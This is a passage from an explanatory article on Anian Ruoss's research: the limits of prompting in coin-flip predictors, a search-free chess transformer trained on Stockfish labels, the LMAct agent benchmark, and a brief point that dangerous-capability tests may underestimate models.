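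Researchers still disagree about whether much of Solomonoff's theory carries over to a trained network. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an argument by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation of Solomonoff induction can have any of its optimality properties. The chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that no universal learning method exists and questions whether the theory is a useful ideal for machine learning. These objections concern the theory's guarantees. Random programs may still be good training data, which experiments can test. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) continued the research on how robust these learned predictors are.

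### What a prompt can do

If a trained model is a Bayesian predictor, a prompt gives it extra evidence about which task it faces. Genewein and colleagues used this idea in their 2025 paper to work out what prompts can achieve. They trained small networks on flips of coins of every bias, then tried to adapt them to a narrower task by adding a prompt or changing the weights.

A prompt can work when the target is a single task that the training covered. For example, a long series of flips with about 20% heads can prepare the network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Short prompts are less effective. With one head in six flips, the formula above gives a 25% chance of heads, and the estimate keeps shifting as more flips arrive. None of the 64 possible six-flip prompts was optimal, but a "soft prompt" of the same length was. A soft prompt consists of adjustable numbers that feed directly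 into the network and don't have to correspond to any real symbol.

Prompts failed when the target was a mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. The ideal predictor starts at 50% and soon moves towards 20% or 80%. But the network treats every flip in a prompt as evidence about a single coin, so a longer prompt concentrates its estimate around one bias and cannot narrow the possibilities to just 20% and 80%. Soft prompts also failed, even with 25 positions instead of six. Changing all the weights worked, and for the transformer so did LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights.

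The theory also implies that a prompt cannot teach a substantially new task, meaning one that requires behaviour unlike anything in training. Predicting a coin with an unfamiliar bias does not count as new if the bias falls within the range seen in training. It is hard to tell which tasks are new to the largest language models, because their training data is so varied. In theory, a prompt could make a perfect Solomonoff predictor perform any computable prediction task, but the prompt might have to be very long. Whether short prompts would be enough is an open problem.

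Changing the weights has drawbacks too. It can make the model worse at its original tasks, so developers have to keep a copy of the old weights. Genewein and colleagues also cite studies in which language models generalised better from examples in a prompt than from weight changes. Their own networks had a single main layer and were given only coin flips, so the experiments support the theory but don't show how often its limits matter for a chatbot.

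Even when a good prompt exists, it may look wrong. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, give the example of a predictor trained on two coins, one with 20% heads and one with 70%. A prompt of only heads is better at making it predict the 70% coin than a prompt with 70% heads, which seems the natural choice. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, while each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If the odds start out even, seven heads and three tails raise them to about 340 to 1, while ten heads raise them to about 276,000 to 1. Someone who did not know which coins were used in training could not easily explain why the all-heads prompt works better.

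Wenliang and colleagues found a similar effect in a game with two slot machines whose payout rates were unknown. They trained predictors on players of varying skill and prompted them with eight moves by an expert. These prompts led to lower winnings than the best possible prompts did, and even lower winnings than a handwritten prompt that showed no exploration. This is a reason to be cautious about prompting AI agents with expert demonstrations, the approach that Ruoss tests in *LMAct*.

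The paper, which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026, also includes a small test on real language models. Wenliang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write prompts for positive and negative film reviews, then measured how much each prompt helped GPT-2 and Gemma-3 predict real reviews. The best prompt's tone did not always match that of the reviews. Finding the best prompt even half the time took about 1,700 reviews, and with 250 the search rarely succeeded. Automatic prompt-search methods typically use batches of about 200 examples, so their choice among similarly good prompts may depend heavily on chance.

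## What did the work on chess, agents and dangerous capabilities show?

In the coin-flip experiments by Genewein and colleagues, changing a network's weights taught it things that no prompt could. Two papers that Ruoss led show a similar contrast on a larger scale. A transformer in one paper learned to play strong chess from 15 billion training examples, while leading language models in the other usually did not improve when given up to 512 expert demonstrations in their prompts.

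### A chess player trained on Stockfish's judgement

Strong chess programs normally search, which means working through possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, asked whether a transformer could play well without doing this. They took their training data from Stockfish 16, the strongest publicly available engine at the time, which does search:

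1. They downloaded 10 million games from Lichess, a chess website, and extracted about 530 million different positions.
2. They gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to score each legal move in each position.
3. They converted each score into a chance of winning.

Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. For a score of c, the conversion is

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 c)).

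A lead of one pawn (c = 100) gives a win percentage of 59%, and a lead of five pawns gives 86%. Scoring the 15.3 billion moves in the full dataset would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

The largest transformer has 270 million weights, which is small for a language model. It reads a position, written as 77 characters, and one candidate move. It then outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of win percentage. The training loss is the same as for a language model, with the correct range in place of the correct next symbol. To choose a move, the program runs the network on every legal move and calculates the expected win percentage,

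Q(s, a) = Σ z · P(z | s, a),

where s is the position, a is the move and z is the win percentage for each range. It normally plays the move with the highest Q, without working through the opponent's replies.

The table shows results from the first version of the paper. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs and use the Elo system, in which a player rated 400 above an opponent should score about 91% of the points. The last column is the share of 10,000 Lichess puzzles in which the program found every move of the solution.

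| Program | Searches during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct (OpenAI language model) | No | did not play | 66.5% |
| AlphaZero's value network alone | No | 1853 | 82.1% |
| Transformer, 9 million weights | No | 2007 | 85.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 93.5% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2502 | 95.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | Yes | 2706 | 99.1% |

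AlphaZero is an earlier DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. The large transformer did better than AlphaZero's networks used without search. Memorisation can't explain its puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. But it was rated 407 Elo points below Stockfish, the engine it learned from, so it should score only about 9% of the available points in games between them.

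Much of the success came from the number of labels. In a smaller experiment with a million games, a network that learned a win percentage for every move was 235 points stronger than one that learned a single win percentage for each position. But a position has about 29 legal moves on average, so the first network had about 29 times as many examples. When Ruoss and colleagues gave both networks 40 million examples, they were about equally strong. A third network, which learned only the move Stockfish rated best, was still about 250 points weaker.

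### Was it really "without search"?

The claim is accurate for how the network evaluates a move. But Stockfish's search produced the labels, so training stored the results of a great deal of search in the network's weights. The title of the conference version, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, makes this clearer, because "amortized" means that the planning happens once, in advance, instead of at every move.

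Stockfish also helped during some games. In an overwhelmingly good position, many moves have a predicted win percentage close to 100%, so the predictions don't show which move finishes the game soonest. In one game, the smallest transformer could have forced checkmate in three moves but played a line that took five. Since the network doesn't store a plan between moves, it could keep switching between winning lines until it drew or blundered. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever the network predicted a win percentage above 99% for all of them and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this.

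This fallback helps the network win from winning positions but not reach them. The ratings therefore measure the network with some assistance, and it is unclear how many points the assistance added. The program also separately checks for moves that would repeat a position for the third time, because the network's only input is the current board, which doesn't show whether a draw by repetition is near.

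It is also possible that the network does something like search internally. With the total number of weights held constant, going from two to eight layers raised puzzle accuracy from 62.3% to 81.3%, while 16 layers gave no further gain. More layers allow more steps of calculation, so the gain is consistent with a network that looks ahead, but also with one that just recognises more complicated patterns.

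### How strong was "grandmaster-level"?

The large transformer reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, or fast chess, over 174 games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 over 228 games against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Humans tend to resign lost positions while many programs play on, and the two groups rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. The transformer also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably than humans do. In most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. Players of national-master strength and above who reviewed its games described an aggressive style with frequent sacrifices.

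A post on the forum LessWrong, *Skepticism about DeepMind's grandmaster-level chess*, questioned the label "grandmaster-level". The title of grandmaster requires a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and the post estimated that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings. The human opponents were also an unusual sample, since players on Lichess have to seek out a bot to play against it. Researchers behind the paper replied in the comments that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and lost only two of 365 games against humans. The writer of the post then withdrew much of the criticism.

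Those results don't resolve another commenter's objection that blitz gives the program an advantage, because humans play better with more time and a program that doesn't search does not. The paper acknowledges that nobody tested the program under official tournament conditions. "Grandmaster-level" seems fair for online blitz against humans, but there is no good evidence that it applies to slower games.

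The first version, from February 2024, also described the transformer as the strongest chess engine without explicit search, to the authors' knowledge. Two weeks later Lc0 (2024), the team behind the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, disputed this. Its latest networks, also without search, were more accurate than the 270-million-weight transformer on 1,000 puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. The team tested its own networks and took DeepMind's results from the paper, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but the difference was large. The October 2024 version added Leela Chess Zero to its comparisons, presented the dataset as a benchmark called ChessBench, and described perfect imitation of Stockfish in its abstract as "still beyond reach".

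Unfamiliar starting positions were another weakness. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, the smallest transformer's rating fell from 2054 to 1539. The networks in the Chomsky-hierarchy paper also struggled with unfamiliar inputs.

The paper's first version lists Ruoss and Delétang as equal contributors. In a LessWrong comment, one author describes the project as the full-time work of two people, "Anian and I".

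### Putting search back

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024), which Ruoss co-authored, started from a similar idea and added search during play. Its transformer has 2.7 billion weights and learned chess, Fischer random chess, Connect Four and Hex from text records. In a single run, it can update the board, list the legal moves and estimate the value of each. It also learned to output the engine's top-rated move, so it can finish won games without Stockfish.

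They tried two kinds of search. In external search, a separate program builds a tree of possible futures and uses the transformer's estimates to decide which branches to explore. This is Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, except that the transformer also predicts the board after each move. In internal search, the transformer writes out the tree as text before choosing a move.

The following ratings come from one chess tournament and are on a different scale from those in the earlier table.

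| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| Transformer by Ruoss and colleagues | 1370 |
| New transformer, no search | 1367 |
| New transformer, 100 search simulations per move | 1435 |
| New transformer, 2,000 search simulations per move | 1707 |
| Stockfish at its highest level | 1990 |

Without search, the new transformer was no stronger at chess than the older one, despite being ten times as large. With a search of 2,000 simulations, it gained 340 points. So search was still useful after training on Stockfish's judgements, at least at this size. But the gain took a lot of extra computation, and Schultz and colleagues note that the searching versions were too slow for real blitz games.

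Internal search also became stronger as the tree grew. In one example, the transformer first rated a losing or drawing move best, then switched to the only winning move after searching one step further. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. But it sometimes moved pieces aimlessly in won positions, so the researchers ended those test games once one side was 12 pawns ahead.

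Both chess papers depend on a strong engine to label the data. Schultz and colleagues say it is an open question how to produce equally good value estimates for ordinary conversation, where no such engine exists.

Ruoss also contributed to two papers on related methods. Mehrabian, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Increasingly Large Extremal Graphs with AlphaZero and Tabu Search*, used two search methods to find networks of 64 to 134 points that have no closed loops of three or four points and more connections than any such networks previously reported. Wenliang, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Bellman Operators over Mean Embeddings*, developed a less computationally demanding way for an agent to learn the whole range of rewards it might receive, instead of just the average, by updating compact summaries with simple linear algebra.

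### Can language models learn to act from examples?

The chess transformer could only play chess. In *LMAct*, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) tested whether general-purpose language models could learn to act by reading examples of an expert at work, which is in-context learning applied to agents. The eight models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, three Gemini models from Google, and GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview and o1 from OpenAI.

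Each prompt contained between 0 and 512 demonstrations, depending on the task and how much input the model could take, and was up to a million tokens long. Each demonstration was a whole game or attempt of up to 100 steps. The prompt didn't explain the rules. The model then played from a new starting position, choosing one action at a time. If it chose an illegal action, the test program substituted a random legal one. Each score is an average over 100 attempts.

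| Task | Best performance | Effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a target on a grid | Most models largely solved it | Gemini models improved when given coordinates; most models got worse when given a grid drawn in text |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | The o1 models matched or nearly matched the expert | o1-mini and o1-preview improved, reaching expert level at 256 |
| Easy crosswords | o1 and o1-preview solved most of them | Little effect for most; two models got worse |
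| Making a simulated cheetah run | About half the expert's score | One or two helped most models; more made them worse |
| Chess against a weakened Stockfish | Even the best model lost most games | Little effect |
| Phoenix, an Atari shooting game | No model beat random actions | One helped slightly; more did not |

More demonstrations usually made little difference and sometimes made performance worse. Ruoss and colleagues call this decline "in-context interference" but do not settle what causes it. On the grid and cheetah tasks, the models mostly chose worse actions rather than illegal ones.

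In a control experiment, the researchers showed each model a single demonstration and then gave it the same starting position, so that it only had to copy the expert's actions. Every model except o1-mini did well. These models could therefore read and reproduce a demonstration, but they had trouble applying many demonstrations to a new situation. The experiments don't settle whether demonstrations are a poor way to communicate a task or the models couldn't make good use of such long prompts.

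In Phoenix, the models hit fewer targets than random actions did because they tended to repeat the same action, and holding down the fire button produces only one shot. Random actions release the button and press it again, which fires more shots. The test also lasted only about six seconds of game time.

The chess result is harder to dismiss because the opponent was the weakest version of Stockfish, which the researchers weakened further by letting it examine only one position. Language models of that period could discuss chess in detail, yet they often proposed illegal moves even when the prompt listed the legal ones. The 270-million-weight transformer, which had learned from billions of scored moves, shows that the difficulty was not with transformers in general. The language models had to rely on what they already knew and a prompt.

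These scores come from 2024 models, several generations behind those of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what AI agents can do now. Ruoss and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound even for the models tested, because a better prompt might have raised the scores. The o1 models could write up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning before each action, a compromise between cost and performance, and they did much worse when limited to 2,048. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested with only one demonstration because of usage limits, so its scores don't show whether more would have helped.

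### Dangerous capabilities and the wider effects of AI

A lower bound is a more serious problem in a safety test. If a model fails at a harmful task, it may be incapable, or the testers may have used a poor prompt or allowed too little reasoning. The experience with o1 shows how large an effect the testers' choices can have. A developer who mistakes a failure caused by those choices for incapability could release a model more dangerous than the test suggests.

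Ruoss's most direct connection to such tests is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. His dblp page lists Mary Phuong as first author and Toby Shevlane as last. Four of Ruoss's regular colleagues are also co-authors: Matthew Aitchison, Elliot Catt, Hutter and Delétang. Hutter, Delétang and Ruoss are listed consecutively, which might mean they worked on the same part, but this is a guess.

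*LMAct*, a six-author paper that Ruoss led, includes an impact statement that is more about work and society than catastrophic risk. It says that automating intellectual labour will have large effects on society, both good and bad, and that the prospect "warrants both enthusiasm and caution". It also says that researchers and developers have a responsibility to raise awareness of possible economic and social harms and to help reduce them.

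They also consider whether the benchmark could do harm by helping others build more capable AI faster. They believe the benefit of a clearer picture of current abilities far outweighs this risk, but they don't argue the point in detail. In the same paper, they recommend the benchmark as a guide for research towards more capable agents, so faster progress is also one of its purposes.

In the chess paper, Ruoss and his seven co-authors are less worried about their own method. They argue that chess has little effect on the outside world, and that a network trained on an expert's labels is unlikely to become much better than the expert, and so unlikely to develop surprising new abilities. The ratings support the second argument for the network on its own. That argument is weaker once someone adds search, which made the later transformer considerably stronger, though still well below Stockfish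 at its highest level.
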